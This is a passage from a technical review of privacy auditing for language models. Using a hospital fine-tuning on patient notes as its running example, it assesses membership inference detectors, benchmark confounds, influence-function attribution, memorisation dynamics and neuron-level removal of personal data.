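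*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses only a model's attention patterns to predict whether a text was in its training data. One version compares each head's pattern with that of the corresponding head in the next layer. The other drops or replaces words, or puts an unrelated passage in front of the text, and measures how much the attention shifts. A small neural network then classifies the text. On WikiMIA-32, a benchmark of 32-token Wikipedia snippets, the second version identified 87.9% of the snippets that were in Llama-2 13B's training data at a 1% false positive rate, with an AUC of 0.996. A plain loss test identified 4.8%, and the best earlier method identified 13.3%.

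The theory is unsettled here too. The paper first predicts that altering a text will shift the model's attention more if the text was in the training data, but later describes attention as more stable for those texts. The classifier can use a difference in either direction, so its high score doesn't establish which account is correct, or whether memorisation causes the difference.

### Results on different benchmarks

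Both teams also tested their detectors on MIMIR. The table compares each detector's AUC for Pythia-6.9B with that of a plain loss test from the same paper. The AttenMIA figures are for the version that alters the text.

| Texts | Loss test in Makhija and colleagues | memTrace | Loss test in Zaree and colleagues | AttenMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| PubMed Central | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
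| GitHub | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

GitHub was the easiest of the three sources for AttenMIA and the hardest for memTrace, and Wikipedia was the reverse. The detectors use different features, which could explain some of this. But the two papers' loss test results differ just as much, even though both apply the same method to the same model, so the teams probably used different texts.

MIMIR has several versions, which differ in how much wording a non-member may share with the training data. Makhija and colleagues mainly used one that allows up to 80% overlap in runs of 13 tokens. When they used a version that allows only 20%, memTrace's AUC on GitHub rose from 0.73 to 0.84 for Pythia-1B. Zaree and colleagues don't say which version they used, but their high loss-test scores suggest it was one of the easier ones.

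Even so, AttenMIA did poorly on some subsets. It detected only 6.3% of the Common Crawl web pages in Pythia-6.9B's training data at a 1% false positive rate. Its average across seven subsets was 51.4%, so the 87.9% figure is much closer to its best result than to its typical one.

### Differences in date and source

WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia articles written before 2017, and its non-members are articles written after 2023. Another common benchmark, BookMIA, compares famous books with books published after 2023. Activations carry information about what a text says, which the model uses to predict the next word. A classifier that uses thousands of activations can therefore learn to recognise articles about recent events.

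Testing the classifier on held-out articles doesn't solve the problem, because they differ in date in the same way. A classifier trained on activations is also more exposed to this error than a loss test, because the loss is a single number and a difference in dates helps the test only as far as it changes that number.

Makhija and colleagues discuss three papers that argue against membership tests on large models. Duan and colleagues (2024) found that the tests barely beat random guessing across model sizes and kinds of text. The usual explanation is that these models train on an enormous dataset for only a few passes, and that texts outside the dataset share many phrases with texts in it. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2025), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, compared membership tests with "blind baselines", which use the candidate text but not the model.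 The blind baselines did better than the best membership tests on the published evaluation datasets they studied. Maini and colleagues (2024) argued that many apparent successes had detected differences in when the texts were written, rather than whether they were in the training data.

Results from MIA-Tuner, one of memTrace's competitors, suggest how much the dates matter. The method fine-tunes a model to classify whether a text was in its training data. With Pythia-1B, it scored 0.98 on WikiMIA but 0.51 on MIMIR's Wikipedia articles, where members and non-members don't differ systematically in date. Makhija and colleagues themselves attribute the high WikiMIA scores of such methods to the benchmark's distinctive distribution.

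*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) provides the other comparison, using a harder benchmark. Each member is the summary of a Wikipedia article as it stood at the end of 2016, and the matching non-member is the summary of the same article after edits in 2024 or later. For LLaMA-65B, a loss test scored 0.74 on a benchmark with different old and new articles, and 0.57 on the matched versions. Wording shared between the original and edited summaries may explain some of the drop, though the benchmark includes only pairs with substantial edits.

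These arguments count heavily against the WikiMIA results, including AttenMIA's 87.9%. They count less against memTrace's 0.89 on MIMIR, which dates can't easily explain. MIMIR's filter might explain it, because it discards non-members that overlap too much with the training data but doesn't filter members the same way. The non-members may therefore contain slightly less common phrasing. The random forest had more features than training texts, and could have picked up such a subtle difference. But the output-based tests stayed near 0.50 on the same articles, so the filter can't have made the two groups differ much in how predictable they are.

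Another experiment gives memTrace some support. The researchers took Wikipedia articles from the training data, replaced about 15% of the words with plausible alternatives, and ran the detector again. For Pythia-1B, the detector flagged only 14.6% of the altered articles. If it had learned to recognise topics, it should have kept flagging them. However, substituting words also makes a text less natural, which probably changes the model's confidence at every layer whether or not the original was in the training data.

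The additional evidence for AttenMIA is less convincing. Its AUC on GitHub stayed at 0.99 on versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, and Zaree and colleagues conclude that deduplication is a poor defence. But the score would also stay the same if the classifier were responding to properties of the texts that deduplication doesn't affect, or if most of the test passages had occurred only once in the original training data.

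The AttenMIA paper also uses its detector to rank GPT-2's generated text by how likely it was to be memorised. The scores correlated at 0.48 with the overlap between the generated text and the real continuation, compared with 0.32 for the best existing measure. However, the paper calculated this on only the 1,000 most similar and 1,000 least similar continuations, which tends to inflate correlations. One of its two examples is an alphabetical list of countries, which AttenMIA gave the maximum score of 1. In Dentan and colleagues' terms, the model could have guessed that list.

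Neither paper reports a blind baseline, although one would take little compute. The original model, before fine-tuning, gives the hospital an even better control. That model has never seen the notes, so a detector trained on its activations should score 0.5. If the detector instead scored 0.80 on the original model and 0.84 on the fine-tuned one, an auditor who reported only the 0.84 would mostly be reporting a difference between the two sets of notes.

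### Tests with better controls

Random assignment removes such differences, as it does in canary audits. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used it when training a family of open language models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights. They collected biographies, court cases, chats, book passages and test questions, and randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. The insertions make up 0.08% of the smaller training set, which has 100 billion tokens. Each model with insertions has a standard counterpart trained in the same way without them.

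This design provides both controls that the detectors need. Texts with zero copies are proper non-members. The standard model provides a check on the detector, since any score above 0.5 there, beyond sampling error, must come from something other than membership. Comparing results across different numbers of copies would also show how much repetition a detector needs before it works. The team adjusted the models' design to suit methods that read predictions from the middle layers. Neither the memTrace paper nor the AttenMIA paper reports results on Hubble, so it is unknown how well their detectors would do there.

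A smaller experiment suggests that measures of attention might be poor signals of membership. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, Shailesh K (2026) fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion weights that fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one. The detector used 46 features, including the loss with different shares of the words masked, the model's uncertainty about those words, the size of its activations and 16 measures of attention. A classifier trained on labelled records from inside and outside that model's own training data reached an average AUC of 0.878 across six kinds of text.

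A harder test used "shadow models", which an attacker trains on other texts to know exactly what is in each one's training data. Shailesh K trained three, fitted the classifier to them and applied it to the original target.

| Features the classifier could use | Average AUC on the target model |
|---|---|
| All 46 | 0.858 |
| All except attention | 0.853 |
| Loss and uncertainty only | 0.843 |
| Attention only | 0.525 |

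Nearly all the information that carried over from one model to another was in the loss and the uncertainty, which don't require access to activations. Attention did hardly better than guessing in this test, which Zaree and colleagues didn't run. The result doesn't refute AttenMIA, because the study used sixteen summary measures, which are much cruder than AttenMIA's separate features for every head, and covered only one small model of an unusual type. The texts also came from MIMIR and were subject to its filter.

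*LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) first ran four existing white-box tests on image models, using members and non-members from the same photograph collections. The tests use gradients, activations, estimates of a record's influence on its own loss, and the size of the change needed to make the model misclassify an image. At a 1% false positive rate, they identified between 0.8% and 1.7% of members, where guessing would identify 1%, so full access to a model is of little use without a good way to exploit it.

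LeakBoost starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until its activations resemble those of the candidate photograph. It then runs the gradient test on the adjusted image instead of the photograph. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of members caught from 1.3% to 20.2% for AlexNet and from 0.9% to 11.8% for a small vision transformer. The share was only 2.2% for DenseNet, and for ResNet-18 it was 0.95%, no better than guessing. The method helped only the gradient test, and the researchers chose its settings using 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members. An auditor who got a low score on a ResNet could not tell whether the model leaked little or the method was unsuited to that network.

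### Tests that use only outputs

An internal test is worth running only if it catches members that an output test misses. Hallinan and colleagues test for membership using only generated text. They give the model the first half of a document, sample 50 or 100 continuations, and measure how much of the real second half each continuation reproduces in matching runs of words. The highest share is the membership score. On the matched Wikipedia versions, this method did as well as or better than every "white-box" test they tried on the LLaMA models. With LLaMA-65B, it scored 0.64, against 0.58 for the best of those tests.

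That comparison doesn't show whether looking inside a model is necessary, though some take it as evidence that it isn't. The paper's "white-box" tests use the loss and token probabilities, and none of them reads activations. The coverage test also performs poorly where the others do. On the Pile, it scored 0.53 or 0.54 for four Pythia models, while the loss-based tests scored between 0.53 and 0.62.

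*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) estimates the missing probabilities by asking a model for the next word many times and counting how often it gives the true word or one with a similar meaning. Averaged across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku, the method identified 42% of members with a 5% false positive rate. The benchmark had only 120 non-members, so 5% is six texts. It is also a successor to WikiMIA and probably has the same problem with dates.

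For a fine-tuned model like the hospital's, output tests are already much stronger. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare the fine-tuned model with the original at the positions where the fine-tuned model's first guess is wrong. Their reasoning is that both models usually predict the easy words well, so those words reveal little. At a hard word, training on the note will have raised the probability of the right answer even if another word is still ahead. For each such position t, let δₜ be the log-probability of the true token under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under the original. The score is

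EZ = (sum of the positive δₜ) / (sum of the negative δₜ, with the sign removed).

Suppose the model guesses wrong at four places in a patient's note, and the changes there are +0.9, +0.6, −0.2 and −0.3. The score is 1.5/0.5 = 3. For a note from another hospital, the changes might be +0.4, +0.2, −0.5 and −0.3, for a score of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The calculation takes one run of each model and no training.

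The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on XSum news articles and tested it on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from the same source. The method caught 82.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The team had kept the version of the model that did best on new text, so this is another case of memorisation that an ordinary overfitting check would have missed. When they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed, the detection rate fell to 1.5%. For Llama-2 7B, LoRA reduced it from 99.0% to 17.6%. The hospital's choice of fine-tuning method therefore matters a great deal, though the larger model still leaked with LoRA.

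Activations may add little after full fine-tuning, where Marek and colleagues' output-based attack on Pythia 1B already reached an AUC of 0.98 or more. Internal signals could help more where output tests do badly, as with LoRA or text from a model's original training, but the evidence there is either confounded or missing. Shailesh K's experiment with shadow models comes closest to a direct comparison. Adding the other 38 features to loss and uncertainty raised the AUC by 0.015.

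### False alarms when members are rare

Even if AttenMIA's best result held up, the share of its flags that were correct would depend on what proportion of the candidates were members. The hospital knows which notes it used and needs a membership test only to estimate what an outsider could learn. Suppose the outsider has notes on 100,000 people, and the notes of 100 of them were in the training data. With a true positive rate of 87.9% and a false positive rate of 1%, the test flags about 88 of the 100 members and 999 of the 99,900 others, so only about 8% of the people flagged are members. In a benchmark with equal numbers of members and non-members, 99% of the flags would be correct.

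A stricter threshold reduces false positives but also misses more members, which limits the benefit. On a collection of Wikipedia text, Ilić and colleagues caught 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate and 14.0% at 0.1%. If one in 1,000 candidates is a member, this tenfold reduction in the false-positive rate only doubles the share of correct flags, from 6% to 12%.

At AttenMIA's detection rate, half the flags would be correct only if the false-positive rate were below 0.09%. MIMIR has 1,000 non-members for each kind of text. Even if a test flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% would take around 3,400 non-members with no false positives.

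The same test's positive results are much more reliable for an outsider who already knows something about the patients. Suppose a former employee remembers who attended the clinic in a certain year, and one in ten of those people were in the training data. Of the people the test flagged in that group, 91% would then be in the training data. A hospital that assumes the attacker knows nothing will underestimate the danger to patients whom colleagues, relatives or insurers already suspect of having attended the clinic.

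## Can memorisation be traced to training records and predicted before release?

The hospital knows which notes it trained on, so its reviewer's questions are more practical than an outsider's. If the model proposes an odd diagnosis code or reveals which drug a patient takes, the reviewer wants to know which notes are responsible. The reviewer also wants to predict which notes the model will memorise, early enough for the hospital to remove or anonymise them.

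When the model reproduces a note word for word, a text search will find the source. Training-data attribution is for harder cases, where the output shares little wording with the notes behind it. It estimates how much each training record contributed to a given output.

### Influence functions

The obvious way to measure a record's contribution is to retrain the model without it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. If the hospital removes record z from n training records, the loss on some other note t changes by approximately

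(1/n) · ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which determines the direction in which z moved the weights. H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes the curvature of the average training loss. Multiplying by its inverse divides by curvature, because the weights move further in directions where moving them raises the loss on the other records less. The product with ∇L(t) converts that movement into a change in the loss on t. A positive result means that training on z helped the model predict t.

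Suppose a model has one weight, θ, which is the number of days it predicts any patient will stay, and its loss is half the squared error. Nine patients stayed 4 days and one stayed 14, so the best θ is 5. The curvature of the loss is 1, and the long-stay patient's gradient is 5 − 14 = −9. The formula predicts that removing this patient will change θ by −9/10, to 4.1, while retraining without the patient gives 4.

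Self-influence is the same quantity with t = z, so it measures a record's effect on the model's prediction for that same record. It is 9²/10 = 8.1 for the long-stay patient and 1²/10 = 0.1 for each of the others. Retraining without the record actually increases the loss on it by 9.5 for the long-stay patient and by about 0.12 for each of the others. Self-influence therefore estimates counterfactual memorisation with little compute, and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) uses it as a memorisation score for language tasks. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) reports higher self-influence for minority groups in a collection of bird photographs, which fits Feldman's argument about rare cases.

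Curvature explains why the score might work on larger models. In the earlier example, the average curvature was 0.01 along the direction used to store only one note, compared with 1 along a direction that every note uses. If the gradients are equal, self-influence is 100 times larger along the direction that only one note uses.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from that point. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, which meets those conditions, but large neural networks usually don't meet them.

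### Measuring influence by retraining

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided the assumptions by retraining. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, and 4,000 on subsets of each of two smaller collections, so every network gave information about every image. Leaving out one record at a time would have taken millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 images.

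About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by about 2.6. In addition, 1,298 test images each depended significantly on just one training image. These results were the first direct evidence for Feldman's theory that memorising rare examples helps a model with similar new ones.

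They tried training the full network once and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This shortcut failed completely at detecting memorised images, so most of the memorisation must happen in the earlier layers. Developers can reduce the number of runs somewhat. When Zhang and colleagues applied the design to text, the document ranking from 192 models almost exactly matched the ranking from all 400, but 192 is still far too many for most developers to train.

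### Attribution in large language models

For a model with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the calculation feasible for models of up to 52 billion weights by refining K-FAC, the approximation behind the curvature edit. They compute the part of the formula that involves the output only once, then combine it with the gradient of each training record. For the hospital's 50,000 notes, this would take about as much computation as one pass of training. Searching a model's original training data takes so much computation that Grosse and colleagues could cover only a fraction of the corpus.

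The method also adds a constant, called damping, to every curvature to keep nearly flat directions from producing enormous scores. This also reduces the weight of the directions most likely to hold a single patient's note, which is a drawback for a privacy reviewer. With damping of 0.1, the hundredfold difference in the example shrinks to (1 + 0.1)/(0.01 + 0.1) = 10.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions poorly match the results of retraining neural networks, and interpret them as estimates of the effect of a small adjustment near the current weights. They also found that a training passage had almost no influence unless phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A note that mentions warfarin before Mrs Aldous might therefore score near zero when a reviewer investigates why the model connects her with the drug.

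In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) give the best test of whether the top-ranked records are the right ones. They chose a property that some training sentences had, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact about two named things, and trained one model on the full training set and one on the set without those sentences. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, and checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each question had the property.

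The best result was for the pattern in sentences like "There are few cars", which appeared in up to 86% of the top ten sentences. The figure reached 51% for two other patterns, but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35% for a model trained on a general collection and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris without France. Some of these may have shaped the answer, since a model can learn that Paris is a common answer to questions about capitals. Others were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attribute to a step that puts all gradients on the same scale.

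The models were small, with at most 5.6 billion tokens of training text, and the team trained each one only once. But the results for larger models are not much better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite 2025 work on models of 7 and 35 billion weights in which documents supporting a fact ranked among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. They also cite a study in which keyword search found text stating a fact more reliably than TrackStar, a leading attribution method. In their own test, influence beat keyword search on facts, but the test gave keyword search little to match except the answer itself.

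Another family of methods follows the whole course of training instead of using only the final weights. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that the formulas behind these methods assumed plain gradient descent, although nearly all current models are trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's updates and carries momentum from one step to the next. Correcting this raised the rank correlation between estimated and true influence from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B fine-tuned on instructions. The low figures came from higher learning rates, where each update is larger and the approximation is worse.

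The Llama result is closer to the hospital's case, but "true influence" there means the effect of leaving a record out of a single update. The hospital would want to know the effect of leaving a patient's notes out of training entirely, over several passes through the data. Errors also grow with the amount of training that follows each update.

So a reviewer should treat the records at the top of an influence ranking as possible sources of the output, and test them by retraining without them to see whether the output changes. For the hospital this is one more fine-tuning run, but at scale it can take a lot of compute. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, spent about 5,700 GPU-hours on retraining to validate their attributions. The reviewer should also choose the attribution method before seeing any rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of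 Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

Like counterfactual memorisation, self-influence underestimates the memorisation of duplicated text, so the reviewer would have to add up the influence of all the copies. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) studies other records' influence on a target training record as well as its self-influence, though only at small scale.

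### What happens when a model memorises a passage

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined how memorisation develops during training. They split the change in a passage's loss at each update into contributions from every record in the batch, from momentum and from weight decay. Each contribution is then a product of three numbers:

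change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment).

Sensitivity is how much the loss on the passage changes when the weights move by a given amount. Update size is how far the contribution moves the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between that movement and the direction that would reduce the passage's loss fastest. It is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

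If a patient's note has a sensitivity of 2, and training on it moves the weights by 0.1 with an alignment of 0.3, the loss on that note falls by 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06. If later updates from other notes each move the weights by 0.5 with an alignment of −0.01, each raises the loss on this note by 2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.01. Six of these updates cancel the original reduction, unless the model trains on the note again.

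The team studied 128 sequences from the training data of Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, split evenly into four groups. A sequence counts as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. "Recited" sequences are memorised and occur more than five times in the data, while "recollected" ones are memorised but occur at most five times. The other two groups are controls, containing sequences that occur equally often but are not memorised. The team left out code and repetitive text, which removes many passages that a model could guess without having memorised them.

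Pythia's developers published checkpoints but not the optimiser's internal state, so the researchers couldn't replay the real updates. Instead, they simulated one update without momentum at each checkpoint, with the sequences under study added to the batch. The results therefore describe what training on a passage would have done at that checkpoint.

In Pythia-1B, the loss on recited sequences diverged from the loss on controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorised sequences, nearly twice the share for the controls. Memorised sequences also aligned better with their own updates, at 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences and about 0.25 for recollected ones, compared with about 0.18 for the controls.

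From step 256 onwards, updates from the rest of the training data worked increasingly against the recited sequences, but their alignment with the recollected sequences stayed near zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that training on other data keeps overwriting recited text and that repetition is needed to restore it, while recollected text occupies directions that other data do not affect. This fits the idea behind the curvature edit. It is also a privacy concern for a patient with a single unusual note, because further training on other patients' notes may not remove it from the model.

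Both learning and forgetting were strongest in the lower layers, where other studies had also found signs of memorised text. The researchers chose 0.002% of Pythia-1B's internal weights by their contribution to memorisation and set them to zero. The model then recited almost none of the 64 memorised sequences, and its predictions on the controls were little worse. However, the researchers had chosen the weights using the same 64 sequences, and they tested only the original prompts, a test that earlier repairs had also passed.

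They also could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the sequences that an existing list identified as memorised. Only a few tokens differed, and the team suspects that small numerical differences between computers were the cause. An auditor who reports only exact matches could therefore get a different count from the same model on another machine. Reporting the share of tokens recovered would be more stable.

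### Predicting memorisation from an early checkpoint

Eichin and colleagues then tested whether their measurements could predict which sequences the finished model would memorise. At training step 10,000 of Pythia-1B, a simple classifier using only the loss classified 84.4% of the sequences correctly, and adding the measurements raised this to 90.6%. For the 6.9-billion-weight model, the figures were 77.3% and 88.3%. Loss seems to become a poorer guide as models grow, because larger models predict the control sequences well too.

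The gain for Pythia-1B is eight sequences out of 128, which could partly be luck, while the gain for the largest model is 14. Predictions based on the new measurements alone were right only 75.0% of the time. The classifier was also trained on sequences whose outcome was already known, so a developer would need a comparable finished model to train it. Eichin and colleagues consider the calculation infeasible for a whole training set and present the prediction as a test of their explanation.

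A method that needs less computation is suitable for one of the hospital's two tasks, assigning diagnosis codes. Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, pause training when the median loss has fallen by 95%. By then the model has learned the easy cases but has not yet memorised the hard ones. They run every training record through this partly trained model and measure how well the last layer's activations fit the record's label. A poor fit suggests that the model will have to memorise the label.

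Their preferred measure projects the activations x onto a random direction v and compares how common the resulting value is among records with label y and among all records. Averaged over many directions, the score is

E[log( p(vᵀx | y) / p(vᵀx) )].

If a pneumonia note's value along a direction is three times as common among pneumonia notes as among notes in general, that direction contributes log 3, or about 1.1. If the value is a third as common, the direction contributes −1.1. The method flags every record whose contributions average zero or less. In a simplified setting, the researchers prove that records with random labels average zero and ordinary records average above zero.

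The early warning was tested on three models with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions. A strong membership attack that needs 100 extra models served as the standard for memorisation. The early warning flagged 65.8% of the records that the finished model memorised and wrongly flagged 23.3% of the rest. It required about two-thirds of a pass through the data, compared with 100 passes for the attack.

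In one of the tests, the finished model memorised 2.8% of the records. If it memorised the same share of the hospital's 50,000 notes, then at these rates about 12,200 notes would be flagged, about 920 of them correctly, and about 480 memorised notes would be missed. The hospital could not inspect that many flagged notes by hand or assume that the unflagged ones were safe. But it could run an automatic check for names on the flagged notes, or have a clerk check the codes on the worst-scoring ones, since a mistyped code is one reason for a poor fit.

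On one model and dataset, the activation score had an AUC of 0.776, barely above the 0.772 for plain loss at the same checkpoint. The activation score's advantage is that a threshold of zero works without tuning. The method covers only classification, so it doesn't help with the discharge summaries.

### A disclosure score for every record

Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, propose a score that a developer can compute for every record as training proceeds. It measures how unusual a record's gradient g is compared with the others in its batch:

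gᵀ S⁻¹ g, where S = (sum of hhᵀ over the other gradients h) + λI.

The small constant λ keeps S invertible. The score has the same form as self-influence, but uses the other records' gradients in place of the curvature. Suppose the weights can move in two directions and the other gradients in the batch all lie along the first, which gives S the diagonal entries 16 and 1. A note with gradient (2, 0) scores 4/16 = 0.25, and a note with gradient (0, 2) scores 4/1 = 4. The two gradients are the same size, but only the second reveals its note's presence, because no other gradient in the batch lies along that direction.

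Computing this score directly would require a table as large as the Hessian. The same score can be computed exactly from a small table of the overlaps between each pair of gradients in the batch, which can be built from numbers already calculated during training. For GPT-2 with batches of 16, this increased the time per update only from 0.53 to 0.59 seconds.

Adding up a record's scores over the course of training gives an upper limit on how much the finished model can reveal about whether the record was in the data. This is a much weaker guarantee than differential privacy. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and gradients that follow a bell curve, while the hospital would probably train with AdamW. The method also only reports the scores and does nothing to limit them.

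In the main test, Abdelghafar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 200 well-known facts and 200 absurd falsehoods, then prompted it with the first 12 tokens of the sentences each method ranked highest. The model completed all of the 20 sentences with the highest uniqueness scores and 35 of the top 40. When sentences were ranked by counterfactual memorisation, it completed 7 of the top 20 and 19 of the top 40. It completed 5 and 9 sentences in two random draws of 20. But all of the top 20 by uniqueness were falsehoods, which were much easier to extract in general. A reviewer could have found many of these falsehoods by checking which sentences the original model predicted badly, and the study doesn't compare its score with that method.

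A second test used a GPT-2 model trained for 100 passes over a collection of news articles. Extraction succeeded for about 70% of the articles in the highest-scoring group and nearly 90% of those in the next-highest group. The score is useful for deciding which records to examine, but a higher score doesn't always mean easier extraction.

This method also handles duplicates poorly. If the batch in the example contains a second copy of the note with gradient (0, 2), the second entry of S rises from 1 to 5 and the note's score falls from 4 to 0.8. The hospital should remove copied text before relying on these scores.

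### Who can use these methods

| Method | What it needs | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on subsets | Training data and code, hundreds of runs | The developer, for small models |
| Influence functions | Final weights, training records, one gradient per record | The developer's reviewer, or an outside auditor who also has the data |
| Attribution along the training path | Checkpoints, order of the batches, optimiser settings | A developer's reviewer, if someone kept the logs |
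| Loss decomposition | Checkpoints, training text, known memorised passages | The developer's reviewer, or outsiders if the model is fully open |
| Early prediction for classifiers | A paused model and all labelled records | The developer's reviewer |
| Gradient uniqueness | Extra code running during training | The developer |

An outside auditor who has only the weights cannot run any of these methods in full. The auditor could still take a note obtained elsewhere, estimate the curvature from similar text and compute the note's self-influence. That would be a membership test, and when Kravchik Taub and colleagues tried a test of this kind on image models, it did little better than guessing.

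The hospital's own reviewer can use nearly all the methods in the table, but several require the hospital to plan ahead. Once training is over, it is too late to pause it at the right moment, and a team that saved only the final weights no longer has the training path. If the reviewer has only the finished model's weights and the notes, influence functions are the only method in the table that the reviewer can still use without mass retraining.

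## Can personal data be found inside a model, and does removing it there stop leakage?

Suppose a reviewer finds that the hospital's model completes "Mrs Aldous can be reached on" with her real telephone number. Retraining the model without her notes would solve the problem, but an engineer might prefer to find the number in the trained model and delete it there. Whether that is possible depends on whether the method only shows where the number is stored or also stops the model from revealing it.

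| Question | Method that can answer it | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model represent telephone numbers as a type? | A probe or sparse autoencoder on its activations | Whether it has memorised any number |
| Has it stored Mrs Aldous's number? | Comparison with a model trained without her notes | Whether an outsider could get the number out |
| Can someone get the number out? | Extraction tests with many prompts | Which components produce it |

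Email addresses are easy to detect inside a model when they are in the text it is reading. In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on each layer of Gemma2-2b, an open model with about 2 billion weights, to separate web texts that contained an email address from texts that didn't. The probe at layer 9 was the most accurate. The probes only had to detect an address in the input, so almost any language model would probably pass this test, including one that had memorised no addresses.

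### Privacy neurons

The first attempt to find individual people's details came from Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*. They looked for "privacy neurons", which contribute most to the probability that the model produces a private item such as a telephone number. The score of a neuron w is

(β/m) · Σ ∂P/∂w, with the gradient taken at w = β/m, 2β/m, …, β.

Here β is the neuron's normal activation on the text, P is the probability of the private item, and m is the number of steps (20). The score uses the averaging from Integrated Gradients, applied to a neuron instead of an input. Since only one neuron changes, the score is roughly how far P would fall if that neuron alone were turned off. If P is 0.40 normally and 0.10 without the neuron, the score is about 0.30. When either of two neurons is enough to produce the private item, both can score near zero.

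To protect several items at once, the method lists the highest-scoring neurons for each private sentence and sets the activations of the most frequently listed ones to zero. The team tested this on BERT-base, a model that fills in blanks in text, after fine-tuning it on the Enron emails. Switching off 200 of its roughly 37,000 neurons lowered the average exposure of 20 memorised telephone numbers from 15.74 to 9.78. Perplexity rose only from 3.07 to 3.11.

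The edit made the numbers much harder to guess, but the model still ranked them far above most other candidates. When exposure is converted back into ranks, a typical number was in about the top 1 in 55,000 of all candidates before the edit and about the top 1 in 900 afterwards. In a BERT model that had never trained on the emails, the average exposure was 1.58, which corresponds to about the top third.

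### Protecting some people at the expense of others

A year later, the same group found that an edit to protect some personal data can make other data more exposed. In *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails, which contain 27,450 telephone numbers. They counted 93 of these as memorised and aimed the edit at the 22 most exposed, assuming that a developer would discover only the worst leaks. The average exposure of those 22 fell from 22.36 to 12.47. Among the 27,357 numbers that the model had not memorised, exposure fell for most but rose for 977, or 3.6%.

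Switching off more neurons meant that exposure rose for fewer of the memorised numbers, but it also made the model worse at predicting text. With about ten neurons switched off, exposure rose for 36 of the 93 memorised numbers. With more than 400 it rose for six, and with more than 2,500 for none, but by then perplexity had risen from 8.83 to 16.74. A hospital that edits its model to protect one patient therefore has to retest exposure for each of the others. Average exposure is not a sufficient test, because it also fell for numbers the model had not memorised.

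All of these were telephone numbers, but Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025), in *PATCH*, describe the same problem across types of personal data, where suppressing one type increases leakage of another. They compared the parts of six models that produce names, locations and mentions of race. Any two types shared between 54% and 96% of their attention heads, but only 23% to 50% of the connections between components. Switching off a whole head to protect names would therefore also disturb the routes that produce locations. Their suggested explanation is plausible, though the overlap figures alone don't prove it.

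### Switching off features for email addresses

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is one reason why switching it off does collateral damage. PrivacyScalpel tries to avoid this with a sparse autoencoder. At layer 9 of Gemma2-2b, the autoencoder rewrites the model's activation a as a much longer list of features z, then rebuilds the activation from them:

z = TopK(W(a − b)) and â = Vz + b.

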